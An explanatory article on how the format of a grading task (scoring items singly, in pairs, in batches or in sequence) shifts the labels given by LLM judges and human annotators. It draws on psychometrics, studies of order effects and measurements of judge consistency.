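# Scoring items one at a time, in pairs or in batches: how the protocol changes the labels that LLM judges and human annotators give

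## The ways of asking a grader for a label

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score, label or compare texts in place of a human annotator. Researchers and companies use LLM judges to mark student answers, flag abusive comments and rate the output of other models, mostly because human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Whoever sets up a human or LLM grader has to decide whether to show it one item at a time, two side by side or a whole batch, and this choice can change the label.

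*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example of a model's grade for one answer changing with the other answers in the prompt. A science question asked how an organism's range of tolerance relates to its optimum condition, and the reference answer placed the optimum within the range. One student wrote: "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance." The human grade was CORRECT. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, also graded the answer CORRECT when it was the only one in the prompt, with a probability of 0.97. Xie and Alanwar then put the same answer into random batches of 25. The model graded it PARTIAL in the first batch, with a probability that rounds to 1.00, PARTIAL in the second (0.85) and CORRECT in the third (1.00). Trivial edits to the first batch's prompt, such as renaming the item keys or rewording the instruction, did not change the PARTIAL verdict.

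Much of the demand for such labels comes from people who train language models. A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two or more responses and a label for which response is better. A reward model is trained on labels like these to give any response a number, which developers use as a signal for training another model. People who evaluate model behaviour need labels too. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, two LLM judges each received 21,600 responses to label. Different uses call for different kinds of label. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes comparing two responses as particularly popular for collecting preferences in safety training. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) links scoring one response at a time with reward modelling and rubric-based grading, where a number has to mean the same thing from one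 item to the next.

### Five protocols

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get coffee out of a wool jumper and gets four responses. Response A gives a short, correct method. B gives the same method in more detail. C recommends hot water and bleach, which would ruin the wool. D is only a question about the jumper's colour.

In *single-item scoring*, which papers call pointwise or absolute scoring, the grader sees the question and one response, and gives that response a score or a label. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) prompt the judge to consider helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, then give an integer from 1 to 9. Four separate calls might return 7 for response A, 8 for B, 2 for C and 4 for D. The experimenter then compares the scores to find the best response. If A and B had both received a 7, they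 would tie. One way to separate them is to average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability that the model gives it, which might produce 7.2 for one and 7.4 for the other.

*Pairwise comparison* puts two responses in one prompt and asks which is better. Four responses make six pairs, so the judge returns six verdicts, such as B over A and A over C. Some prompts force a choice and others allow a tie. Wang and colleagues also try a five-way version, in which the judge can call a response slightly or significantly better. A judge may favour a response because of its position in the prompt (position bias), so experimenters often run each pair in both orders and combine the results. A pairwise verdict doesn't show how good either response is. D would beat C even though D doesn't help with the stain. The six verdicts also may not form a consistent ranking, because a judge can prefer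 A to B, B to D and D to A.

In *listwise ranking*, the judge sees all the responses in one prompt and returns them in order, such as B, A, D, C. No response receives a score, so the ranking doesn't show whether the responses are good or bad. Wang and colleagues use two versions of the prompt for sets of seven responses. The judge either gives the list straight away or first writes out all 21 pairwise preferences. In a reduced form of listwise ranking, the judge picks only the best response, as in a test in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that uses four completions per prompt.

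*Batch scoring* also puts many items in one prompt, but each gets its own score or label, so the output looks like that of single-item scoring (A 7, B 8, C 2, D 4). The items can be unrelated. In the grading task of Xie and Alanwar, each item has its own question and reference answer, and the prompt asks for one digit per item, where 0 means incorrect, 1 partially correct and 2 correct. The prompt also states that each answer is graded on its own, but the model writes its digits one after another, with all 25 texts and its own earlier digits in the context. Pairwise scoring, as Wang and colleagues use the term, is batch scoring with two items, in which the judge sees two responses together and gives each a number.

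In *sequential scoring*, the grader receives the items one after another in the same conversation or session and can still see or remember its earlier verdicts. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) compares this with starting a fresh conversation for every item, using yes-or-no questions such as whether a piece of code is ready for production. A judge scoring the jumper responses sequentially would score A first, then B with A and its 7 still in the conversation, and D after three responses and their scores. In batch scoring, by contrast, the grader has already read D when it scores A. Human annotators nearly always work sequentially, because they remember some of the earlier items even if the screen shows one at a time.

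| Protocol | What the grader sees at once | What comes back for A to D | Calls for 4 responses | Calls for N items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-item scoring | One response | A 7, B 8, C 2, D 4 | 4 | N |
| Pairwise comparison | Two responses | A winner for each pair | 6, or 12 in both orders | Up to N(N − 1)/2, or N(N − 1) in both orders |
| Listwise ranking | All the responses | B, A, D, C | 1 | 1, if everything fits in one prompt |
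| Batch scoring | k items | A 7, B 8, C 2, D 4 | 1, with k = 4 | N/k, rounded up |
| Sequential scoring | One new response, plus the earlier ones and their verdicts | A 7, B 8, C 2, D 4 | 4 turns | N turns |

Labels from one row of this table can often be converted into labels from another, since a set of scores implies a winner for every pair and a set of winners usually implies an order. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), cautions against relying on such conversions. Converting a label assumes that the grader would have given the same result if asked for it directly.

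### Counting the calls

With four responses, the differences in the number of calls are trivial. With 1,000 items, single-item scoring takes 1,000 calls, batches of 25 take 40, and comparing every pair takes 499,500, or 999,000 in both orders. A sorting algorithm could put 1,000 items in order with around 10,000 comparisons, because it infers many of the results: if A beats B and B beats C, it places A above C without comparing them. That inference fails when preferences are circular, which is why Wang and colleagues say the number of comparisons needed to sort N items by pairwise judgment grows with the square of N.

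Few people compare every response in a dataset with every other. Graders compare a response only with other responses to the same prompt, so a preference dataset with two responses per prompt needs one comparison per prompt, or two if the grader sees each pair in both orders. Nectar, a dataset with seven responses to each of 183,000 prompts, would need 21 comparisons per prompt, which comes to nearly four million in total.

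Batch scoring grew out of the wish to make fewer calls. Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023), in *Batch Prompting*, introduced the idea for language models in general, with judging as one possible use among many: if each call handles b samples, N calls become N/b. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, work through a typical case from social science. Coding 100,000 texts on four variables, with one text and one variable per call, takes 400,000 calls. Putting 25 texts in each prompt and asking for all four variables at once brings this down to 4,000. (Fewer calls do not mean proportionally lower costs, since each prompt is longer.)

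The second figure combines two ways of reducing the number of calls. Batching the texts alone would leave 16,000 calls, and asking for all the variables together, which Pipal and colleagues call stacking, would alone leave 100,000. The terminology is not settled. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses "batched evaluation" for a judge that checks one response against many rubric criteria in a single call. Such a prompt contains no other responses, so they cannot affect a verdict, but the verdict on one criterion might still affect the next. Comparing results on "batching" therefore requires checking whether each paper means several texts or several criteria per call.

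### Accuracy, consistency and validity

Papers on LLM judges use several overlapping terms for label quality. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for instance, treats "judgment validity" as one component of reliability and measures it by accuracy and by agreement with existing labels. It helps to distinguish three properties.

*Accuracy* is agreement with a reference label, usually one from human annotators. The verdict on the student's answer was accurate in the single-item prompt and in the third batch, and inaccurate in the other two. For pairs, accuracy is the share in which the judge picks the response that people preferred, and a tie commonly counts as half right. The reference labels were also collected under a protocol, which may differ from the judge's. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) gives the example of SummEval, a widely used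 benchmark of news summaries. Its human annotators rated five summaries together on a scale of 1 to 5, whereas later studies had LLM judges score the summaries singly or in pairs, sometimes on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. Disagreement between the judge and the annotators in such a study could come from the grader or from the protocol.

*Consistency* means that an item keeps its label when only the presentation changes, such as its place in the prompt, its neighbours or the wording of the instruction. Measuring it requires a second run with a different presentation, but no reference labels. Repeating an identical prompt is a much weaker test, because a judge that always prefers the first of two responses will pass every time. That fault appears only when the order is swapped.

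*Validity* is the hardest of the three to check, because it concerns whether the label measures what its users intend. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that is consistent but not valid to a thermometer stuck at one reading. The paper sets two conditions: the verdict must stay the same after an edit that doesn't affect the quality in question, and it must change after an edit that does. A judge that grades every student answer CORRECT always meets the first condition and never meets the second, yet its accuracy is 70% if 70% of the answers are correct.

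A capable judge can still give invalid labels if the question is wrong. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study of several models working together. The study was meant to measure false assertions, but the judge had to spot statements that contradicted the facts. An agent that reported a teammate's mistake also produced such a statement, so the judge counted the report as a hallucination. Three capable judges made the same error under the same scoring, so agreement between them could not have exposed it. High agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee validity either. If human annotators reward length when they mean to reward helpfulness, a judge that also rewards length will agree with them. *LLJ Cards*, by Chehbouni and colleagues, follows measurement theory and treats validity as a property of how people interpret scores in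 a particular context. On that view, a judge tested on summaries still needs testing before anyone uses it to grade safety.

### From scores to decisions

People seldom act on a score directly. A moderator removes a comment or leaves it up, and a teacher gives the mark or withholds it. A *decision threshold* is the lowest score that gets a yes in such a decision. Xie and Alanwar have models rate comments for harm from 0 to 4 and count a comment as flagged from level 2, which stands for insults or harassment aimed at a person. Moving a comment from 1 to 2 therefore changes the decision, while moving it from 3 to 4 changes only the score. For student answers, their threshold is CORRECT, so the two PARTIAL verdicts in the opening example count as failures.

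Whoever runs the grader chooses the threshold, and the same judge can look strict or lenient depending on where it is set. Chen and colleagues therefore ask each judge for a graded score, then apply a range of thresholds themselves to compare the judges.

The *flip rate* is the share of items whose decision differs between two conditions, such as two random batchings of the same items. For pairwise comparison, it is the share of pairs whose verdict changes, typically when the two responses swap places. The decision on the student's answer flips between the first and third batches but not between the first and second.

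Accuracy can stay the same while many decisions flip. Suppose a grader makes yes-or-no decisions on 1,000 answers under two different batchings and gets 200 wrong each time. Accuracy is 80% both times, but the number of flipped decisions can range from 0, if the same 200 answers are wrong, to 400, if the two sets of errors don't overlap. Xie and Alanwar show that for yes-or-no decisions, the flip rate always equals the sum of the two error rates minus twice the share of items that are wrong in both conditions.

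If an item gets a yes in a random batch with probability p, two independent batches will disagree about it with probability 2p(1 − p). Even an item that gets the same decision in nine batches out of ten will therefore flip between two random batches 18% of the time. Some flips occur without any meaningful change, because numerical noise can change a close decision when the same prompt runs again, and so can a trivial edit such as a renamed key. The flip rate for batching should therefore be compared with the rate from reruns and trivial edits.

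## How human annotators judge items alone, side by side and in sequence

People who build LLM judges usually check them against human labels, but human labels depend on the protocol too. To score a response from 1 to 9, an annotator forms an impression of how good it is and then chooses a number to match. *Certainty in Categorical Judgment of Size*, an experiment in which people rated the size of objects on a screen, describes rating in these two steps. The impression is noisy because the same object doesn't always look the same size. Turning it into a rating adds uncertainty because there are fewer ratings than sizes, and an object near the boundary between two ratings sometimes gets one and sometimes the other. Annotators can't check helpfulness against a physical measurement, as they could with size, so one annotator's 7 can be another's 5.

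Annotators don't always give the same item the same label twice. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled examples of a rhetorical construction in research papers, including whether each was annoying. Each annotator received 80 items a second time without being told. One changed 19 labels (24%) and the other changed 13 (16%).

### What comparison was meant to fix

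An annotator who only has to say which of two responses is better doesn't need to decide what a score of 7 means. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to turn such comparisons into measurements with his *law of comparative judgment*. He assumed that an item doesn't produce the same impression every time. *Uncertainty-oriented Order Learning for Facial Beauty Prediction* (2024), which applies the theory to ratings of faces, explains that impressions vary with the person judging and the surroundings, and usually follow a bell curve. The centre of the curve is the item's scale value, S. Thurstone called its spread, σ, the discriminal dispersion.

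In a comparison, the annotator picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If two curves overlap, the weaker item sometimes wins, and the closer the two scale values are, the more often this happens. The share of wins therefore gives the distance between the items. For responses A and B, the general law is

S(B) − S(A) = z × √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2r × σ(A) × σ(B)),

where r is the correlation between the two impressions and z is the point on a standard bell curve below which the share of B's wins lies. Thurstone's simplest version assumes that all items have the same spread and that the impressions are uncorrelated, which reduces the right-hand side to z × σ × √2.

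For the four responses about coffee on a wool jumper, if 76% of annotators prefer the detailed method (B) to the short one (A), z is 0.71 and B is 1σ above A. If 92% prefer B to the response that only asks about the jumper's colour (D), z is 1.41 and B is 2σ above D. A must then be 1σ above D, so the model predicts that 76% of annotators will prefer A to D. A researcher can test this prediction by collecting those comparisons.

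The method can measure the distance between two responses only if annotators sometimes disagree about which is better. If everyone prefers A to the response that recommends bleach (C), z is infinite and the comparison shows only their order. The scale also has no zero point, so it can't show whether any of the responses is good enough to use. And although annotators who compare responses don't have to choose a number, their impressions are still noisy.

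### How context changes a score

An annotator who scores items one at a time still compares each one with remembered or imagined items. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* gives the example of waiting for feedback on coursework. The number of days is a fact, but students can judge whether it is acceptable only by comparing it with other waiting times.

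The psychologist Allen Parducci proposed a formula for this in 1965, known as *range-frequency theory*:

judgment = w × R + (1 − w) × F

R is the item's position in the range, from 0 for the worst item in the context to 1 for the best. F is its rank, also scaled from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the range counts relative to the rank. *Being paid relatively well most of the time* lists support for the theory from judgments of wages, personalities and the sweetness of drinks, among other things.

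Suppose a response has an underlying quality of 6 out of 10, w is 0.5, and the annotator spreads judgments evenly over a scale from 1 to 9. The table shows the score the response would get in each of three sets of five responses.

| Qualities in the set | R | F | Judgment | Score from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, **6**, 10 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 6.0 |
| 2, **6**, 8, 9, 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 4.0 |
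| 2, 3, 4, **6**, 7 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 7.2 |

The first two sets have the same best and worst responses, but the response's score differs by two points between them because the middle responses are weak in one set and strong in the other. With a threshold of 5, the response passes in the first set and fails in the second. Replacing the 10 in the first set with a 7 raises the unchanged response's score by another 1.2 points.

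If w were 0, only rank would matter, and any five different responses would average 5, however good or bad they were. For any w, the best response in the set gets a 9 and the worst a 1. Real annotators remember items from outside the set, which limits this effect, but the theory gives a reason to doubt that an average score of 6 means the same thing in two separately labelled datasets.

### Anchoring, contrast and assimilation

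*Anchoring* is the pull of a judgment toward a number or verdict seen just before it. In the best-known demonstration, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Participants who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports these results and finds a similar pull in language models. The usual explanation for the human results is that people start from the number they saw and don't adjust far enough. Researchers have since found anchoring in courtroom sentencing and property valuation, including among experts and people with an incentive to be accurate.

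Even an earlier item with no number attached can affect a judgment. *Contrast* pushes a judgment away from the preceding items, and *assimilation* pulls it toward them. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) illustrates contrast with a very tall person who makes others seem shorter, and assimilation with an unethical politician who makes other politicians seem less ethical. After a terrible response, an annotator who would normally give the next one a 5 might give it a 6 because of contrast or a 4 because of assimilation.

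Annotators sometimes notice that earlier items affect their scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator reported giving texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. This is a contrast effect, but we can't tell from one person's report how large or common it is.

### Measured effects of order

Some of the oldest measurements come from search engine research, in which people called *relevance assessors* label how well documents answer a query. In 2013, Scholer and colleagues had 82 people rate documents on a four-point scale. *Relevance Assessments for Web Search Evaluation* (Sakai, Tao and Zeng, 2022) describes how the researchers used three search topics with 48 documents each, controlled whether the first 20 documents were of high, medium or low relevance, and compared the ratings of the other 28. Assessors who started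 with low-relevance documents gave later ones higher ratings, according to *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which repeats the design with language models.

Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, measured how the surrounding documents affect relevance judgments. Assessors judged the same documents relevant 54% of the time when the surrounding documents were chosen at random or because their relevance was uncertain, but only 42% of the time when they were chosen as likely to be relevant. Assessors seem to have applied a stricter standard when the surrounding documents were relevant.

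Annotators may also avoid extreme scores for the first items they see. Eisenberg and Barry (1988) found this when they gave assessors 15 document descriptions on paper, in rising or falling order of relevance. The assessors were perhaps keeping the highest and lowest scores free for later documents. Sakai and colleagues suspect that the study's seven-point scale was the main cause, since it is hard to give a 1 or a 7 before seeing what else is in the set. Their own assessors chose from only three relevance levels and could go back and correct their labels.

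In that much larger study, eight assessors labelled each of 32,375 topic-document pairs. Four started with the documents that many search systems had ranked highly, and four saw the documents in random order. The order had almost no practical effect on how well assessors agreed with one another, but it affected which documents they favoured and could change the ranking of the search systems. Agreement is a poor test for order effects because a shared ordering can push all the assessors the same way. In a follow-up, *On the Ordering of Pooled Web Pages, Gold Assessments, and Bronze Assessments*, Sakai, Tao and colleagues conclude that assessors' training and motivation may matter more than the order.

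Order effects also appear in professional decisions with serious consequences. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires all tended to avoid repeating their previous decision:

- US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it in the previous case. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #46* puts the sample at 150,357 cases from 1985 to 2013. The researchers estimate that the order of cases reversed about 2% of decisions.
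- Baseball umpires were 1.5 points less likely to call a pitch a strike after calling the previous one a strike, across 1.5 million called pitches.
- In a field experiment in India with 188 loan officers, described in Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?*, officers were 8 points less likely to approve an application after approving one, if they earned money for every approval. The tendency was weaker when their pay gave them more reason to be accurate.

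The researchers favor the *gambler's fallacy* as an explanation, the belief that a random sequence should even out quickly. A judge who expects to grant about half of all claims may see three good claims in a row as suspicious. Contrast would produce the same pattern, because approved cases are usually strong and a strong case makes the next one look weaker. The researchers could not completely rule this out. The pattern was stronger after longer streaks and among less experienced decision-makers.

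For text annotation, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether a worker's previous label helps predict the next one once the correct label is taken into account. Their model is

label now = β0 + β1 × previous label + β2 × correct label + noise.

If workers judged each item on its merits, β1, the coefficient on the worker's previous label, would be zero. Anchoring and assimilation make it positive, while contrast and the gambler's fallacy make it negative. Mathur and colleagues used a logistic version for yes-or-no labels. Among workers with at least 60% accuracy, β1 was −0.17 for deciding whether one sentence follows from another and −0.57 for deciding which of two events happened first. The odds of giving a particular label were therefore about 16% and 43% lower, respectively, if the worker had just given it.

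Scores for machine translations showed the opposite bias, shifting towards the previous score. On a 100-point slider, β1 was +0.03 for good workers, small but clearly above zero. In a worst-case comparison, translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because they had all seen the translations in the same order. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the task, so it has to be measured before anyone can correct for it.

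Labels can also change steadily over a session. Beck and colleagues analysed 44,550 annotations by 908 people, who each labelled up to 50 tweets in a random order. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive language". Fatigue or boredom could explain this, but everyone who annotated a given batch saw it in the same order, which makes it difficult to separate possible causes. In the group's earlier work on the same dataset, moving the two questions about each tweet from one screen to two also changed the share of positive labels, by five to seven points.

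Drift can also happen between sessions. One annotator for *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* found 5.6% of the 2026 examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The items came in random order, so the jump affected all groups of papers alike and distorted the absolute rates more than the comparisons between groups.

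### Judging side by side

Seeing two items together can reverse a preference. Christopher Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller and $20 for the larger, while people who saw both offered $19 and $27.

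Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Anyone can see that a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary. The cover therefore dominates people's judgments in *separate evaluation*, where each person sees one option, whereas *joint evaluation* shows them both options and lets them compare the number of entries.

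Seeing responses side by side can help annotators in the same way. An annotator who knows nothing about wool might accept C's advice to use hot water and bleach if C is the only response on the screen. If the screen also shows A, which recommends something completely different, the annotator at least has a reason to question C. B's extra detail lets the annotator see what A left out. The human ratings in SummEval also come from joint evaluation in this sense, because annotators saw five summaries at once.

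Joint evaluation can also exaggerate differences that hardly matter. Hsee and Jiao Zhang (2004) call this *distinction bias*: people who compare two options overestimate how much the difference will affect someone who experiences only one of them. A slightly longer response can look much more thorough beside a shorter one, even when a user would be happy with either. Most chatbot users see one response at a time, so separate evaluation is closer to their situation when the label is meant to predict their satisfaction. Joint evaluation shows annotators more of the relevant evidence when the label is meant to identify the better of two responses.

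### Rating scales compared with choices

*Comparing Rating Scales and Preference Judgements in Language Evaluation* (Belz and Kow, 2010) reports three pairs of experiments in which evaluators judged the fluency and clarity of the same texts. One experiment in each pair used a rating scale, and the other asked which of two texts was better and by how much. With the preference version, evaluators agreed more with one another and with their own earlier judgments, and the experiments detected more differences between the systems that had written the texts.

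*Best-worst scaling* gets more information from each choice. The annotator sees a small set of items, typically four, and picks the best and the worst. If an annotator picks B as the best jumper response and C as the worst, this settles five of the six pairs, leaving only A against D. Each item appears in several sets, and its score, from −1 to 1, is the share of times annotators chose it as best minus the share they chose it as worst.

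Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale. Annotators used each method to judge how positive or negative they found about 3,200 English words and short phrases. To measure reliability, Kiritchenko and Mohammad randomly split the annotations in half, calculated scores from each half and checked how closely the two sets of scores matched. With the same total number of annotations, best-worst scaling was significantly more reliable.

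That is good evidence about consistency, but it has limits for anyone who labels chatbot responses. Four words take a moment to read, but four long responses take much longer than one, so an equal number of annotations doesn't mean equal work. High reliability also doesn't establish validity. The scores are still relative, so a mediocre item that only appears with three terrible ones will score 1. For this reason, researchers vary which items appear together.

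### When earlier items help

Seeing other items can help new annotators, who don't yet know how good or bad the items will get. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that in research on human raters, seeing earlier scores can help with calibration when individual ratings are noisy. Suppose three annotators rank responses identically but give the same one a 4, a 6 and an 8. If they all first see a similar response labelled 6, their scores should move closer together. This makes the labels more consistent, but it makes them more accurate only if the example deserved a 6.

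Mathur and colleagues' translation data fit the idea that people calibrate as they go. For good workers, β1 fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence session to 0.015 in the last third. It did not decline for workers who failed the quality checks. Scholer and colleagues likewise argued that assessors adjust their standards as they see more varied documents, and recommended showing them documents of several relevance levels early on. In 2017, the organisers of one search evaluation gave assessors an initial set of documents to help them learn about the topic, and let them revise their first labels.

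Some projects show annotators a suggested label for each item. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) tested this with students. The share of suggestions they accepted barely changed between two rounds, going from 73% to 72% in one group and from 68% to 69% in another. It should have risen if the suggestions had made the students complacent. The students with good suggestions produced more consistent labels and still corrected many of the suggestions.

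Unlike the items that happen to come first, deliberately chosen examples can be the same for every annotator and have labels that an expert has checked in advance. Mathur and colleagues recommend showing the remaining items to each annotator in a separate random order. The order still affects individual scores, but its effects differ between annotators and tend to cancel out in the average.

Sometimes, though, annotators should take the preceding items into account. *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) compared emotion ratings of spoken utterances presented in random order with ratings made with the preceding utterances as context. Annotators who had context rated the emotions as more positive on average. Randomizing the order would reduce the influence of unrelated neighbouring items on such ratings, but it would also remove information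 about what the speaker meant.

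## Scoring one item at a time

A single-item prompt usually contains an instruction, a scale, a rubric that describes each score, and the item itself. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical template, in which the judge must assess a response strictly by the rubric, write feedback and then give a whole number from 1 to 5. The template can also include a reference answer that deserves a 5.

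In the rubric for the question about coffee on a wool jumper, a 1 might mean advice that would damage the wool, a 3 a method that works but leaves out an important step, and a 5 a complete and safe method. The judge reads the rubric and response A, writes a sentence or two about the response, and gives it a score, perhaps a 4.

### Two ways to read the score

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a digit. Before writing the score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that for response A the probabilities are 0.1 for a 3, 0.5 for a 4 and 0.4 for a 5. The most likely score is 4, and that is normally the score the judge writes. The *expected score* weights each possible score by its probability:

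0.1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.3

If another response had probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, its written score would also be 4, but its expected score would be 3.7. Some providers don't offer the token probabilities needed to calculate an expected score, but averaging many sampled scores gives an approximation.

Wang and colleagues compared the two readings on pairs of responses for which human preferences were known. The expected score was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across several models, datasets and kinds of prompt. With single-item scores from 1 to 9, it raised accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

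Nearly all of this 4-point gain comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's written scores tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half right. On those pairs, the expected score was higher for the better response 72% of the time, which is 22 points better than half. A 22-point gain on 17% of pairs adds 3.7 points overall. A finer scale didn't have the same effect, because even with 99 possible scores, GPT-4o's written scores tied on 20% of pairs, presumably because the model kept using the same few numbers.

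Asking for an explanation before the score can make the expected score less useful. Once the judge has written that a response is clear but incomplete, for example, it may put nearly all the probability on one score. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy with expected scores fell from 79.3% to 72.7% when it explained its score first, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. These 2024 models wrote brief explanations, so the result may not apply to newer models trained to reason at length.

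The expected score doesn't help every judge. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that it raised average accuracy on pairs from 76% to 80% for Llama 3.3 70B but lowered it from 74% to 64% for Qwen3 14B, whose token probabilities were poorly calibrated. They also asked judges whether a response was good and used the probability of "yes" as its score, which raised Qwen3 14B's accuracy to 78%. But most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so they matched graded human scores less well.

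### What isolation guarantees

If the judge scores each item in a fresh call, it sees only that item, so the score can't depend on other items or on the item's position in a batch. Single-item scoring is therefore separable by design, and a developer can add 1,000 responses to a dataset without affecting the scores already in it.

Scoring an item alone doesn't guarantee that it will get the same score on a second run, or that a slightly better item will get a higher one. It also doesn't ensure that a given score means the same thing from one judge to another. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The strictest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. With a fixed pass mark, the judges would fail very different numbers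 of students, although the correlations alone might make them seem interchangeable.

### Agreement between runs

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0, the model always takes the most likely one. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges score responses to 5,000 prompts at a temperature of 0.7, with ten runs per response. The most consistent judges gave their own most frequent score only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. We would expect this when several scores are plausible. In the example above, a judge that sampled from its probabilities would give response A a 4 only half the time.

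Setting the temperature to 0 removes some but not all of this variation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the flip rate between repeated runs fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining flips probably come from tiny rounding differences in the provider's computations, which can depend on how a server groups requests from different users. The server can therefore process an isolated prompt together with unrelated prompts, even though their text is not part of the judge's input.

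Random variation matters much less for averages than for individual labels. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test with 30 prompt-response pairs, each scored five times at three temperatures. The standard deviation of an item's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 1.01 at temperature 1, but the average scores ranked the items about equally well at every temperature. This test was fairly easy because the items came from three widely separated levels of sycophancy. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the temperature moved one judge's average result over 3,771 records by at most 0.6 percentage points, whereas changing the prompt's format could move an average by more than 5 points.

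Repeated scoring can't correct an error that the judge makes every time. Sunkavalli found that one or two calls per essay were enough for a fairly stable score, but averaging three did not generally make the judges as accurate as a second trained human. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which the judge ranked physics essays in a similar order from run to run, but its ranking had almost no correlation with the human one.

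### Bunched scores and ties

Judges tend to give high scores to responses they see alone. Girrbach and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 70B gave even the rejected responses in a preference dataset an average score between 7 and 8 on a scale from 1 to 10. Their explanation is that most responses seem good when there is nothing to compare them with.

When most scores fall between 7 and 9, many pairs of responses tie. The table shows how often the response GPT-4 preferred got a higher, equal or lower score from each of three judges.

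| Judge | Scale | Higher | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Doubling the number of scores reduced ties for all three judges but also produced more wrong orderings. Llama 3 70B's correct orderings rose by 11 points and its wrong ones by 4. InternLM2.5 20B broke about half of its ties and got nearly as many of them wrong as right, so the extra scores mostly added noise. When a judge ties two items, it doesn't always have a preference that more scores would reveal, although comparing the items side by side sometimes reveals one.

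### Rubric order, score labels and scales

Changes to the prompt that don't alter the meaning of any score can still change the scores. At temperature 0, Li and colleagues compared a standard rubric, listed from 1 to 5, with several rearranged or relabelled versions:

- Listing the rubric from 5 down to 1 changed 20–24% of GPT-4o's scores, depending on the dataset, and up to 46% of those from the small model Qwen3-8B.
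- Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18–20% of GPT-4o's scores.
- Roman numerals changed 16–23%.

Most changes were small. With the reversed rubric, the GPT-4o scores that changed moved by about 1.2 points on average. The reversed rubric also slightly improved GPT-4o's correlation with human scores on both datasets with human scores. Adding a reference answer marked as a 5 changed about 45% of GPT-4o's scores and improved accuracy. Reference answers with lower marks pulled several judges' scores towards those marks, much like anchoring in people.

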